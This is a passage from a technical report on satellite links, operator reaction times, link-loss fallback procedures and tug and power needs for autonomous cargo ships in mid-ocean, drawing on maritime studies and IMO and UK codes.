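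A second broadband link could keep video available if the first fails. GEO broadband could carry one video stream with a longer delay, while another LEO network could carry video and keep the delay short. With L-band as a third link, the ship could drop from several video streams to one when the first link fails, and to stills and radar when the second fails. This setup costs more, and a shipping company might reasonably decide that its operators will never need to steer by video in mid-ocean.

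Even a slow backup is more useful if it runs all the time. The ship and the shore centre can send their most important messages over both links at once, and the receiver can use whichever copy arrives first. Commands, exception reports and a target list together need about 7 kbps, or roughly 2 GB a month, which fits within the 10 GB L-band plans described earlier. If Starlink drops out for a second, these messages still arrive over L-band, delayed by no more than that link's latency. Constant use also reveals a broken backup straight away, perhaps while the ship is still close enough to port to turn back.

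## How quickly a shore operator can intervene

An operator ashore has to notice an alarm, work out what is happening and choose what to do, which can take minutes even over a perfect link. A message reaches the ship in under half a second, even through a geostationary satellite. In most mid-ocean interventions, nearly all the delay therefore comes from people and the ship's slow response.

### From detection to a new order

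An intervention begins when the onboard system detects something it cannot handle. Software might take 30 seconds, or several radar sweeps, to tell where a new echo is heading. The alarm then reaches shore in about 0.3 seconds through a GEO satellite, or about 0.1 seconds through a LEO network.

How soon an operator notices a problem depends partly on the alarm. In the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), 13 people, including nautical students, seafarers and vessel traffic controllers, supervised simulated cargo ships at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Each completed four half-hour sessions, three with an incident such as a rudder failure or another vessel breaking the collision rules. Average reaction times for the three incidents were 16, 55 and 65 seconds. Arholm left out sounds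 and pop-up messages so that participants would not rely on them, so operators at a centre with ordinary audible alarms should react faster.

The operator then has to understand the situation. Some of the best evidence on how long this takes comes from captains called to the bridge by a junior officer. Like a shore operator, the captain may have to take control quickly while knowing little about the problem. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). In an emergency, the mariners needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. The slowest needed ten minutes, and experienced captains were no faster than others.

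These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk doesn't have to make. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that suggest someone already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more.

The table adds up a fast and a slow intervention, allowing 30 seconds for the decision itself.

| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard system confirms the threat | 30 s | 30 s | Assumption |
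| Alarm reaches shore | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | LEO; GEO |
| Operator notices | 16 s | 65 s | Arholm |
| Operator understands the situation | 20 s | 174 s | Wróbel and colleagues |
| Operator decides | 30 s | 30 s | Assumption |
| Order reaches the ship | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | LEO; GEO |
| Total | 96 s | 300 s | |

The satellite link accounts for about 0.2% of the total time in both cases. The slow case probably counts some time twice, because the captains' 2.9 minutes already includes responding to the call. It is still not the worst case, since some captains took much longer than average.

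### Two ships meeting head-on

Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each have a closing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. If the onboard system detects the other ship at 6 nautical miles, they will meet in 12 minutes. The ships get 9 metres closer during a 0.6-second round trip through a geostationary satellite, and 2.5 nautical miles (about 4,600 metres) closer during a five-minute takeover.

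The operator has less than 12 minutes, because the ship needs room to turn. Suppose that one ship turns by an angle φ when the two are a distance D apart, and the other holds its course at the same speed. Their closest distance as they pass is then

m = D sin(φ/2)

For the ships to pass one nautical mile apart, a 30-degree turn has to take effect when they are still 3.9 miles apart, or a 60-degree turn when they are 2 miles apart. The ships reach those distances 4.3 and 8 minutes after detection. If a large ship takes 90 seconds to respond to its rudder, the order has to arrive within 2.8 minutes of detection for the 30-degree turn and 6.5 minutes for the 60-degree turn.

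The fast operator can use either turn. The slow operator is too late for the gentle turn but can still make the sharp one with a minute and a half to spare. If an operator took ten minutes to understand the situation, as the slowest captains did, the ships would meet before the order arrived.

*Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship's Collision* takes a similar approach with data from a ship simulator. It uses the turning circle of the ship that must give way to estimate how long a delay would make a remotely commanded turn too late to prevent a collision, and where the ships would collide.

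In practice, the operator often has much longer. Large ships normally broadcast their positions by AIS. If both antennas are 30 m above the water, the radio horizon is 45 km, or 24 nautical miles, which gives 49 minutes' warning at 30 knots. The collision rules also require both ships in a head-on meeting to turn to starboard, so they should pass farther apart than in this example. The operator has less time when a vessel has no AIS and the radar picks it up late.

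### A small boat one mile ahead

Suppose a ship traveling at 15 knots first detects a small unlit boat 1 nautical mile ahead. If the boat is drifting, the ship reaches it in four minutes. If the boat is approaching at 10 knots, they meet in 2.4 minutes.

A ship that turns by an angle φ at a distance D from a drifting boat passes it at a distance of D sin φ. For the ship to pass a quarter of a mile away (about 460 m), a 60-degree turn has to take effect 0.29 miles from the boat, 2.8 minutes after detection. The ship takes 90 seconds to respond, so the order has to arrive within 81 seconds of detection. Even the fast operator needs 96 seconds, and the slow operator's order would arrive a minute after the ship had reached the boat.

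Replacing a GEO satellite link with a LEO one would not solve this, because it saves about half a second and the fast operator is 15 seconds late. The onboard system has to turn or slow the ship itself, and the operator can only check and improve on what it does.

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) proposes an alarm screen that shows what the ship has detected, the manoeuvre it plans and a countdown to the start of that manoeuvre. The operator can choose another manoeuvre or take control, but if nobody responds in time, the ship carries out its plan. A slow operator therefore doesn't delay the ship, but loses the chance to correct a bad plan. Porathe argues that the onboard system should never hand control to an unprepared operator.

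He also suggests that each ship should have an estimate of how quickly its operator can respond, which depends on what else the operator is doing. The ship could then raise the alarm earlier when the operator needs more time. In the head-on example, an operator who needs five minutes can still order the 60-degree turn if the ship detects the threat at 5.25 miles. Every extra minute of takeover time adds half a mile to that distance.

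A larger experiment supports giving operators more time and better information. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, some navigators and some video gamers. In one simulated incident the system detected the problem and handed over control, and in another the operator had to detect it and take over. Participants performed worse when they had 20 seconds to intervene instead of 60, and when they had no decision-support system. Neither group outperformed the other, so experience at sea evidently did not make up for a lack of time.

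### Japanese trials of steering by satellite

Delay matters more when someone steers from moment to moment. Sasaki and Okazaki, in *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication* (2017), tested this on the Shioji Maru, a 50-metre training ship. An officer on the bridge spoke rudder orders, which software turned into short codes and sent by satellite to a helmsman. For safety, the helmsman's steering station was in another room on the same ship.

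Communication took about 1.5 seconds in each direction, including the time to recognise speech and play it back. A 20-degree turn took 80 seconds, and the ship overshot its new heading by 2.8 degrees. The researchers added software that moved the rudder as soon as the officer spoke, without waiting for the helmsman. This cut the turn to 60 seconds and the overshoot to 1.0 degree.

Okazaki (2021), in *Development of remote ship maneuvering system for mutual telexistence*, reports later trials with the helmsman on land. The rudder started to move an average of 4.3 seconds after the officer's order. Even with a GEO satellite, the signal's travel time would explain only about half a second of the delay. The rest came from speech recognition, other processing and the helmsman's reactions.

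Okazaki tested whether people could tolerate such a delay by varying it at random in a virtual-reality ship simulator and assessing their stress from their heartbeat and a questionnaire. They felt stress at delays of 3 seconds or more when turning in clear water, and 2 seconds or more when avoiding another ship. A GEO round trip of 0.6 to 0.8 seconds is well below both thresholds, although the steering software also needs to be quick.

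These limits may be too generous for a crewless ship. Only the rudder's response was delayed for the participants, whereas a shore operator also sees the ship's surroundings late. The tests measured stress rather than mistakes, and Okazaki does not report how many people took part.

Slow software can cancel out the benefit of a fast link. In the harbour trial by Bokern and colleagues, commands took an average of 283 ms over 5G and 625 ms over 4G, while replies took about 50 ms on either network. The 4G commands took about as long as a full round trip through a geostationary satellite.

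Road vehicles are much more sensitive to delay than ships. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) simulated a car that had to stay in its lane, with 30 runs at each of six latency settings. The car strayed further as the video delay increased. Raising the command delay as well, from about 10 ms to 83 or 108 ms, made the car less stable and caused more runs to end early.

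Those limits probably don't apply to a ship in open water. In 0.6 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres, about two car lengths, while a 200-metre ship at 15 knots travels 4.6 metres, or 2% of its length. The experiment also used an automatic controller to steer the simulated car, so it does not show how well people adapt to delay. But it suggests engineers should test video and command delays together, because a system that works with one may fail with both.

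None of these ship trials degraded the operator's video on purpose. They therefore give no minimum picture quality for safe steering.

### Variable delay, frozen video and old data

An operator can learn to allow for a constant delay. In the 20-degree turn that Sasaki and Okazaki describe, the officer normally orders the rudder back to the middle once the ship has turned 15 degrees. If the ship turns a third of a degree per second, an operator can correct for a constant 3-second delay by giving that order one degree earlier. But if the delay jumps between 0.5 and 6 seconds, the right correction varies from 0.2 to 2 degrees, and the operator can't tell how much to use.

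Delayed orders can also arrive together. If an operator orders "5 degrees more to starboard", sees no response and repeats the order, the ship turns 10 degrees if both orders then arrive. An order to steer a particular heading, such as 095 degrees, is safer because repeating it changes nothing. Each order should also carry an expiry time so the ship can reject it if it arrives too late.

Frozen video is more dangerous than a steady delay because the operator may not notice it. If two ships are closing at 30 knots and the picture froze a minute ago, the other ship is half a nautical mile nearer than it looks. The operator may also keep increasing the rudder angle because the bow on the screen isn't moving.

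Old data that isn't marked as old causes similar errors, even when every instrument works. On a slow backup link, a radar picture may be 40 seconds old and an AIS report 10 seconds old. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the radar shows the other ship about 620 metres too far away and AIS about 150 metres, so the operator might mistake one ship for two.

Japan's MEGURI2040 project on crewless ships treats communication delay as a matter of training. Murai (2026) says in *Multi-vessel Monitoring* that operators must be able to combine instrument data with different delays. Kondo's *Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (2026) would require every remote operator to account for delay when perceiving, deciding and acting.

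The display can show the age of each measurement and fade or remove any that are too old to use. The ship marks each measurement with the time it was taken, and the shore computer subtracts that from the current time. Both can set their clocks by satellite positioning.

A predictive display estimates where each vessel is now. It multiplies the vessel's speed by the age of the data and moves the vessel's symbol that far along the last known course. If both ships have held course and speed, this removes the 620-metre radar error. If the other ship turned 30 degrees just after the radar sweep, its predicted position is still wrong by about 160 metres. The display should therefore distinguish predicted positions from measured ones.

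Okazaki describes a more elaborate method, in which a machine-learning system trained on successive radar images removes noise, picks out moving objects and predicts later images. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes running a copy of the ship's navigation software ashore, so the operator can still follow events during short communication interruptions. But without new data, the copy cannot show a boat that has just appeared, and its picture becomes less reliable the longer the interruption lasts.

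### Supervising several ships

The MUNIN project envisaged one operator for six ships in the open ocean, and fewer ships per operator in busier waters. Arholm notes that the project did not explain how it had chosen or tested that number. Arholm then tested it in a small study, assigning each participant one, three or six ships. People with six ships reported a significantly higher workload and poorer awareness than people with one.

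The effect on their measured performance was less clear. Reaction times averaged 37 seconds with one ship, 25 with three and 52 with six, but each group had only about four people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. In one incident, the closest distance to the other vessel averaged about 200 metres for people with one ship, 56 with three and 37 with six. Across all the incidents, however, the number of ships had no significant effect on passing distance.

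Veitch and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested more people. Participants performed worse when supervising three ships than when supervising one. Monitoring passively for half an hour rather than five minutes affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. Real watches last for hours, so fatigue and boredom may matter more in practice.

Murai had an experienced captain monitor four ships while sensors tracked the captain's eyes and heartbeat. His mental workload stayed stable, and where he looked depended on how busy the waters were. But he was watching replays, so he could not intervene. The result also may not apply to less experienced operators. Monitoring four ships that need no intervention is much easier than taking control of one while the other three still need attention.

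Even rare alarms sometimes overlap. Suppose each ship needs 15 minutes of the operator's attention once a day, at a random time. With three ships, a second one needs help while the operator is still busy about once every 16 days. With six ships, this happens about once every three days. Doubling the number of ships makes overlaps five times as frequent because there are 15 possible pairs instead of three. A storm or a network failure that affects several ships makes overlaps even more likely.

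A second operator can take over one of the ships, as in the research project that Krogness describes, but also needs time to understand the situation, and the first operator may be too busy to explain it. In Wróbel and colleagues' survey, captains rated the handover from the officer on watch as effective in 27 of their 37 most stressful calls, but the bridge alarms as effective in only 18. A crewless ship has no officer to explain the problem, so its alarm messages have to be much better than those bridge alarms.

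One ship can also raise many alarms. Porathe reports that the generators of the cruise ship Viking Sky raised 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine o'clock one morning in 2019, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down automatically in a storm, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground. If six ships raised alarms at the morning's rate, their operator would get one about every two minutes. The centre's software should therefore group repeated alarms and highlight the pattern, because an operator who dismisses them one by one may miss it.

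Ships that raise alarms at the same time may also compete for communication capacity. One operator can properly watch video from only one ship at a time, so the centre could receive video from that ship and continue receiving radar pictures and target lists from the others. If a second operator needs the same video, the centre should copy it ashore instead of having the ship send it twice.

### Which tasks an ocean link can support

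How fast a link must be depends on how long the task can wait. The table applies when the link is working and the operator has received the alarm.

| Task | Time available | LEO broadband | GEO broadband | L-band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new route | An hour or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order a new heading for a ship 6 miles away | A few minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if messages arrive within seconds |
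| Steer by video in open water | Seconds per correction | Probably, if the picture is steady | Possibly, at low speed | No |
| Avoid a boat first detected at 1 mile | Under 90 seconds | No | No | No |
| Steer within a few metres of another vessel | About a second | No | No | No |

Remote operators can avoid some of the difficulty by planning a ship's route instead of steering it. In a trial by the Japanese shipping company NYK, an operator ashore used a tug's cameras and sensors to plan its route and avoid collisions. The captain on board approved the plans, and the tug followed a route of about 6.5 nautical miles in Tokyo Bay. The trial still revealed problems with ship-to-shore communication, according to The Maritime Executive's *NYK Tests Remote Controlled Tug off Port of Yokosuka*. On an autonomous ship in mid-ocean, with no captain on board, the onboard system would have to carry out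 the plan and react to changes.

An ocean link is unsuitable for steering close to another vessel, mainly because it can be interrupted. If a tug approaches a disabled ship at 2 knots, or about 1 metre per second, it moves only about 0.6 metres during a GEO round trip of 0.6 seconds. But if the video freezes for eight seconds, as long as the Starlink outage in Dubrovnik, the tug moves 8 metres closer, which may be all the space between the vessels. Someone on the tug, with a direct view and a short-range radio link to the ship, is much better placed to control the approach.

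## What the ship does when the link is lost

When a ship loses contact with its operator, the onboard system has to detect the loss and follow a plan that people approved before departure. The plan has to do more than stop the ship, because a ship stopped in mid-ocean may drift for days before anyone reaches it.

### From the first missed message to recovery

The ship and the shore centre check that the link still works by sending each other regular messages called heartbeats. For time-critical messages in MUNIN, Rødseth and Kvamstad suggested reporting missing data at once, but confirming only every five seconds that the link is open. Sending a 100-byte heartbeat every five seconds uses 160 bits per second in each direction.

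A link can fail in only one direction, so each heartbeat should include the number of the last heartbeat received from the other side. Without this, the ship could keep receiving heartbeats from a centre that no longer receives its own, without detecting the failure.

Heartbeats should come from the control software, not the modem, because a connection can work while the software at the other end does not answer. Rødseth and Kvamstad distinguish this case from a failed connection. Unresponsive software needs a restart, while a failed connection means that the ship has to navigate by itself or enter a safe state. These heartbeats don't show whether anyone is at the operator's desk, so the centre could add a button that the operator has to press every few minutes.

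A cargo ship in mid-ocean might use the following sequence. The times are only examples, because IMO's code sets none.

1. The ship and the centre each send a heartbeat every 5 seconds.
2. After 15 seconds without one, the ship treats the main link as failed.
3. It moves alarms, commands and telemetry to the backup link and stops sending video.
4. It continues in a degraded state, with reduced service to the operator.
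5. If the backup fails too, the onboard system ends any remote steering, navigates by itself and starts a longer timer, called the grace time.
6. When the grace time runs out, or another fault makes it unsafe to continue, the ship enters a fallback state.
7. Meanwhile the ship keeps trying every link. Once one has worked steadily for five minutes, the ship checks who is at the other end and offers to return control.

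The five-minute wait in the last step stops the ship from switching back and forth when a link keeps failing and returning.

### How long to wait

A short timeout causes false alarms, and a long one delays the response. If heartbeats go missing at random with probability p, the interval between them is h seconds, and the ship raises an alarm after k misses in a row, the number of false alarms per day is about

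N ≈ (86,400 / h) pᵏ

With a heartbeat every 5 seconds and 1% of them lost, an alarm set to sound after a single miss would go off 173 times a day. Requiring two misses in a row would reduce this to 1.7 times a day, and requiring three would reduce it to once every 58 days. Each additional miss required makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and delays detection by only five seconds.

Real losses come in clusters, so the timeout also has to be longer than an ordinary gap. The eight-second Starlink outage in Dubrovnik could have blocked two heartbeats but not three. The transport protocol can also cause delays. Rødseth and Kvamstad calculated that TCP could take up to 5.8 seconds to resend a lost message on a 128 kbps link with a latency of 0.6 seconds, so a three-second timeout would raise alarms while the link was still working.

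A 15-second delay in responding to a lost link hardly matters while the onboard system is navigating, but it matters more when an operator is steering. A ship turning at a third of a degree per second would turn another 5 degrees before the onboard system responded, and the operator couldn't cancel the order. Steering messages should therefore also serve as heartbeats, the regular signals that show the link is working. Sending two 100-byte messages a second takes only 1.6 kbps, and the onboard system could take over after two seconds without one.

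The right timeout also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Switching to a backup causes almost no disruption, so the ship can do it after 15 seconds. Stopping can delay the ship by hours and create new dangers, so the grace time should be much longer. If a ship needs its operator once a day, at a random time, the chance that it needs help during a 30-minute wait is about 2%, and during a three-hour wait about 12%. In the July 2025 Starlink outage, every ship that relied only on Starlink would have stopped under a 30-minute limit, wherever it was, but none would have stopped under a three-hour limit.

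### Degraded states, fallback states and contingency plans

The code sorts these situations by whether the ship is still within its operational envelope, the documented conditions in which it can operate safely. Its full text is annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

| Term in the code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | Something has deviated from normal, but the ship is still within its envelope | The main link fails and the backup is good enough |
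| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a predefined state | Both links stay down too long, so the ship slows and holds its bow into the wind |
| Contingency plan | People or systems act because the ship has gone beyond its fallback state | The engine then fails, and the owner sends a tug |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state, and an accident could follow | The ship heads into a busy strait with no operator |

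The loss of both links can fall into different rows, depending on how the owner has written the envelope. If the envelope requires a working link at all times, the ship has to enter a fallback state at once. If it allows three hours of silence in open water, the ship is only in a degraded state for those three hours. The envelope has to cover connectivity and all reasonably foreseeable degraded states, so an owner could argue for such an allowance. But under the code, remote operators should also always be able to take over, which is hard to reconcile with long planned silences.

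The definition of a fallback response covers entering a fallback state, staying in it safely and recovering from it. A design that specifies only stopping the engine covers just the first. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may also need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Continuing slowly and holding position under power are not independent, because both need the engine.

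Other organisations use different terms. JSTRA's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, a Japanese manual, uses "fallback" for the countermeasures that reduce risk when the automated or remote operating system cannot work properly, which could include measures that IMO would count as part of a degraded state. EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, has used "Minimum Risk Condition" for a safer state that a ship enters after an abnormal one. IMO's own code is not fully consistent. Its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which would normally be a degraded state elsewhere in the code.

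The code also has a rule that machinery should support the predefined fallback states and tolerate connectivity that is "lost or below an acceptable threshold". An engine controller that shuts down whenever shore commands stop would break this rule if the fallback state needs propulsion. A controller that keeps executing the last command for full speed and hard rudder would also be dangerous. The controller should instead switch to commands from the onboard navigation system as soon as the remote ones stop. The threshold matters because a link that still carries data, but too little or too late, can be harder to detect than a dead one.

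Connectivity must also stay "at capacity" after a single failure. A strict reading would rule out a 128 kbps backup for a 4 Mbps link, but owners set the connectivity requirements separately for each voyage phase and mode of operation. If the ocean phase requires only 128 kbps, the slow backup is enough, but the owner then can't count on steering by video during that phase.

The ship should also raise an alert when it enters a fallback state, or when it needs to and cannot. If both links are down, the alert will not reach the shore. The operator then has to infer the ship's state from the loss of contact and the agreed fallback sequence, so the centre needs a copy of that sequence with the same timers.

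### Continue, slow down or stop

The table compares six possible responses to a lost link, assuming that the ship can still detect other vessels.

| Response | Deep water | Heavy weather | Traffic | Failed propulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the approved voyage | Yes | Usually, if the approved limits leave room to adjust course and speed | In light traffic, but not into a port or busy strait | No |
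| Slow down | Yes | Yes, while the rudder still works | Usually helps | No |
| Hold position under power | Yes | Only roughly, with the bow into the waves | If the ship can still move out of the way | No |
| Drift | Yes | Risky | No, because the ship cannot give way | Often the only choice |
| Divert to an area with coverage | Yes | If the route avoids the storm | Often leads into busier water | No |
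| Wait for boarding | Yes, perhaps for days | Boarding may be impossible | Only if others can see and avoid the ship | Yes, while drifting |

Continuing on the planned route is often the best response in mid-ocean. The master has already approved the route, the ship keeps full use of its rudder, and other ships can predict its movements. How long the ship can continue without contact depends on its distance from difficult water. A ship 600 nautical miles from a busy port approach has 40 hours at 15 knots to regain contact. If it is still out of contact by then, it can stop in a waiting area that the owner chose before departure, clear of the main traffic and closer to help.

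For this to work, the ship must know its position even when jamming has disrupted satellite positioning. The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024) calls for at least three independent sources of position and suggests inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured motion, to bridge gaps.

Slowing down helps most when the ship detects something late. At 8 knots instead of 15, it takes 7.5 minutes rather than 4 to reach a drifting boat one mile ahead. Slowing helps less when the other vessel is moving fast. If a ship is approaching head-on at 15 knots from 6 miles away, slowing from 15 knots to 8 increases the time before they meet from 12 minutes to just under 16. Slowing also saves fuel. Propulsion power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so in calm water a ship needs about a twenty-seventh as much power at 5 knots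 as at 15. But the rudder depends on water flowing past it, and a ship that goes too slowly in a storm may be unable to keep its bow into the waves.

Diverting makes sense if the cause is local, such as jamming or a gap in coverage. It doesn't help in a network-wide outage, and it helps little if a terminal breaks in mid-ocean. From a point 1,500 km from either shore, a ship would need 54 hours at 15 knots to reach land, and its destination may be as close as anywhere else. The ship also can't get a new route approved while the link is down, so the master has to approve alternative routes, and the conditions for using each one, before departure.

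The British code, from the Society of Maritime Industries, relies more on stopping the craft. If a craft loses every link that can carry an emergency-stop command but can still observe its surroundings, it should first take a safe course and speed. If no link returns within "an appropriate grace time", it should cut its propulsion to a safe level. If it can't observe its surroundings either, it should cut its propulsion to that level immediately. This is sensible advice for craft under 24 metres, the code's main focus, because a small survey boat near a harbour stops quickly and a support boat can collect it.

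Stopping can be dangerous for a large ship. If it slows evenly from 15 knots to a standstill over ten minutes, it travels another 2.3 km. It then loses the use of its rudder and usually turns side-on to the wind, which in heavy seas can make it roll until cargo breaks loose. It can no longer get out of another ship's way, and other ships may not have to avoid it. The collision rules reserve the status "not under command" for vessels that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances, so a ship with a working engine that its own software has stopped probably does not qualify. Stopping is still the better choice if the ship can no longer detect what is ahead.

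### Why the ship can't anchor

A ship that loses its link in the open ocean generally cannot anchor and wait, because the water is too deep. An anchor holds mainly because a long stretch of chain lies along the seabed and keeps the pull horizontal, so ships commonly let out several times the depth of the water. A large cargo ship carries perhaps 350 metres of chain for each anchor. At five times the depth, that is enough for water 70 metres deep, while the ocean averages about 3,700 metres.

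A ship has to use its engine to hold position in mid-ocean, because its winch could not lift an anchor chain long enough to reach the seabed. Chain made from 76 mm steel weighs about 126 kg per metre in air, so 4 km of it would weigh about 500 tonnes.

Near land, an anchor may be the last chance to stop a ship from drifting ashore. The code calls for anchoring arrangements that the ship or a remote operator can activate during fallback states and emergencies. The onboard system should check the depth first, because an anchor released in deep water can pull out all its chain and be lost.

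### The wait for a tug

A tug 1,000 nautical miles away, making 12 knots, takes

1,000 / 12 ≈ 83 hours

to arrive, or about three and a half days. If bad weather slows it to 8 knots, it takes 125 hours. Towing the ship the same distance back at 6 knots takes another week. Until the tug arrives, the ship has to keep itself powered, upright and visible.

Essential electronics do not need much energy. If the satellite terminals draw 0.2 kW, the navigation computers and network 1 kW, the radar 1 kW, the lights and radios 0.3 kW, and the sensors for fire, flooding and stability 0.5 kW, the total is 3 kW, or about 250 kilowatt-hours over 83 hours. A 20 kW pump running for an hour a day adds about 70 kilowatt-hours. Either a large battery or a small diesel generator using roughly 100 litres of fuel could supply this, but the generator would have to run for days without anyone to clear a filter or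 fix a leak.

The rules may not require a ship's power to last through the 83-hour wait. Under the code, electrical power should last throughout a fallback state, but for emergencies the code refers to the periods in SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. SOLAS requires 18 hours of emergency power for most essential services on a cargo ship. That may be enough when a crew can make repairs, but it is less than a quarter of the wait.

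The code also requires a stability control system that keeps working in fallback states, detects excessive motion and suggests a better course and speed. A drifting ship can't change course or speed, so its cargo lashings must be strong enough to hold while it lies side-on to the waves. A leak of one tonne an hour would let in 83 tonnes of water before the tug arrives, and loose water inside a hull makes a ship less stable. The pumps and fire-fighting equipment therefore have to work without an order from shore.

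The risk of collision depends on the traffic. With one ship under way for every 4,500 square kilometres of ocean, the average calculated earlier, and with those ships moving at 15 knots in random directions, the number that would pass within a distance r of a drifting ship in time t is

n = 2rvt / 4,500

with distances in kilometres. For r = 1.85 km (one nautical mile), v = 27.8 km/h and t = 83 hours, n is about 1.9. If the drifting ship presents a target 200 metres wide and nobody takes avoiding action, the chance of a collision during the wait is about 10%. Most ships do keep a lookout, so the real risk is much lower, but only while the drifting ship's lights, sound signals and AIS still work. In a busy shipping lane the risk could be many times the average.

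A shore centre may also lose contact with several ships at once. EMSA's risk control options include making sure that a whole fleet can enter minimum risk conditions. If many ships stop at the same time, there may not be enough tugs for all of them.

### Regaining contact safely

When a link returns, the ship first has to check who is calling, because an attacker could jam the real link and then offer a false one. The ship can send the caller a new random number, which the shore centre signs with a secret key. The ship then checks the signature. A recording of an earlier reply fails because the number has changed. The ship also needs to accept valid keys after a long silence. If the centre's certificate expired during the outage, the ship might lock out its own operator. After a security breach at the centre, IMO wants communication to resume only once the owner has confirmed that the centre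 is secure again.

When the link returns, the operator needs the current situation before the history, so the ship should first send a status summary and a fresh radar picture, with the stored telemetry sent in the background. At 128 kbps, a 10 kB summary of the ship's position, speed, alarms and nearby vessels takes less than a second, and the radar picture takes 20 seconds. Telemetry stored at 32 kbps during a 2.5-hour outage comes to 36 MB, which takes 37 minutes to send at 128 kbps or 72 seconds at 4 Mbps.

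The onboard system should stay in control until the operator is ready. Rødseth and Kvamstad describe a three-way handshake in which the centre requests remote control, the ship replies that it is ready, and the centre confirms that it has taken over. If a message is lost, the sender repeats the exchange from the last confirmed step. If that fails, both sides treat the link as lost. If the final confirmation is lost, the operator may believe that the centre has control while the ship is still steering itself. The display should therefore show "in control" only when the ship reports that the centre has control.

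Rødseth and Kvamstad proposed that the ship could switch automatically to a second shore centre when it loses contact with the first, which requires staff at both centres at all times. If the first centre's internet connection then returns, its operator might order a turn without knowing that the second centre has taken control. IMO's code prohibits control from two places at once. The ship can enforce this by numbering each period of control and requiring the current number on every order. If the second centre's number is 8, the ship rejects orders from the first centre that are still marked 7.

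If no long-range link returns, a boarding team can use MUNIN's short-range rendezvous link. Rødseth and Kvamstad wanted this link to have a separate control unit, connected directly to its own radio receiver, so the team could still slow or turn the ship if the main controller had failed. The unit would also be able to switch off the main controller so that the two could not give conflicting orders. They preferred AIS or digital VHF to Wi-Fi and similar systems, which have too short a range or are too easy to jam. AIS and digital VHF are also easy to jam, and because they have no built-in security, the team's orders need encryption and a digital signature to prevent pirates from using the link to take the ship.

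Under the code, the master should be physically on board whenever other people are, so the boarding team probably has to include someone qualified to take command. The ship must prevent anyone ashore from starting machinery while the team is working on it. The team also has to isolate the fire-extinguishing system before entering a space it protects, because some systems release gas that can suffocate people.

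### If the engine fails at the same time

Suppose a 200-metre ship is making 15 knots in a North Atlantic gale, 1,000 nautical miles from the nearest available tug. A switchboard fault cuts power to the pumps that keep the engine running. It also destroys the router that serves both satellite terminals, so the ship loses both of its links even though different companies provide them.

| Time | On the ship | Ashore |
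|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engine stops and both links fail | Data stops arriving |
| 15 seconds | The onboard system detects the loss of both links and turns away from nearby traffic while the rudder still works | The centre raises an alarm |
| 1 minute | The emergency generator supplies the radar, lights and steering gear | The operator can't tell whether only the links have failed |
| 10 minutes | Attempts to restart the engine fail; the ship shows "not under command" lights and reports that status by AIS | A second centre also fails to make contact |
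| 1 hour | The ship drifts at 1.5 knots | A satellite receives the AIS report, and the owner hires a tug |
| 7 hours | The ship is still drifting | The tug sails |
| 103 hours | The tug arrives | The operator speaks to the tug's crew |

The tug needs more than 83 hours because it takes six hours to get ready and the ship is drifting directly away from it. When the tug sails, the ship is 1,010 miles away and the gap closes at only 10.5 knots.

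If a switchboard fault disables the engine as well as the link, the ship can no longer continue its voyage or hold its bow into the waves, and can only drift. If the designers assessed and tested drifting as a fallback state, the ship enters that state. If every fallback state they defined needs the engine, the ship is in an unsafe state and depends on its contingency plan. Under the code, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and a switchboard fault is an obvious example.

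AIS lets the owner hire a tug after an hour. Without it, the operator might assume that the ship was still following its approved route at 15 knots. The tug would also have trouble finding the ship. If the ship could be drifting at anywhere from 1 to 2 knots, in a direction uncertain by 30 degrees either way, the search area after 103 hours would be about 57,000 square kilometres.

Emergency power has to last just as long. A generator with enough fuel for 18 hours at full load can run for 103 hours only if its fuel use averages 17% of the full-load rate. The ship therefore has to switch off everything nonessential while it still has plenty of fuel.

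If the waves are too high for anyone to board when the tug arrives, its crew may still be able to connect a tow. The code calls for emergency towing equipment that the ship or a remote operator can activate if there is no other quick way to deploy it. The tug's crew could request the towline over the rendezvous link if the link's radio and control unit still have power. The British code adds that a responding vessel should be able to pick up the towing gear easily, and recommends that owners prepare towing plans and consider agreeing terms with a salvage company in advance.

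A second router and satellite terminal on their own battery would have kept the operator in contact. At 200 watts, they would have needed about 21 kilowatt-hours for the whole wait. The owner could have hired the tug within minutes, and engineers ashore might have found a way to restart the engine. Without a restart, the tug would still have taken more than four days to arrive.

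## What ocean voyages with autonomous ships have shown

Mechanical faults have interrupted several ocean voyages by uncrewed craft, including one that lost an engine in the middle of the North Pacific. People often cite voyages by autonomous vessels together, although they test different things. When software steers a large crewed ship, the voyage tests navigation, while the crew can still handle everything else. A small uncrewed boat has to run for weeks without repairs, but endangers few people if it fails. Only a large uncrewed ship has to handle both navigation and weeks without repairs at full scale, and few have gone far offshore.

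### Prism Courage, steered by software with a crew aboard

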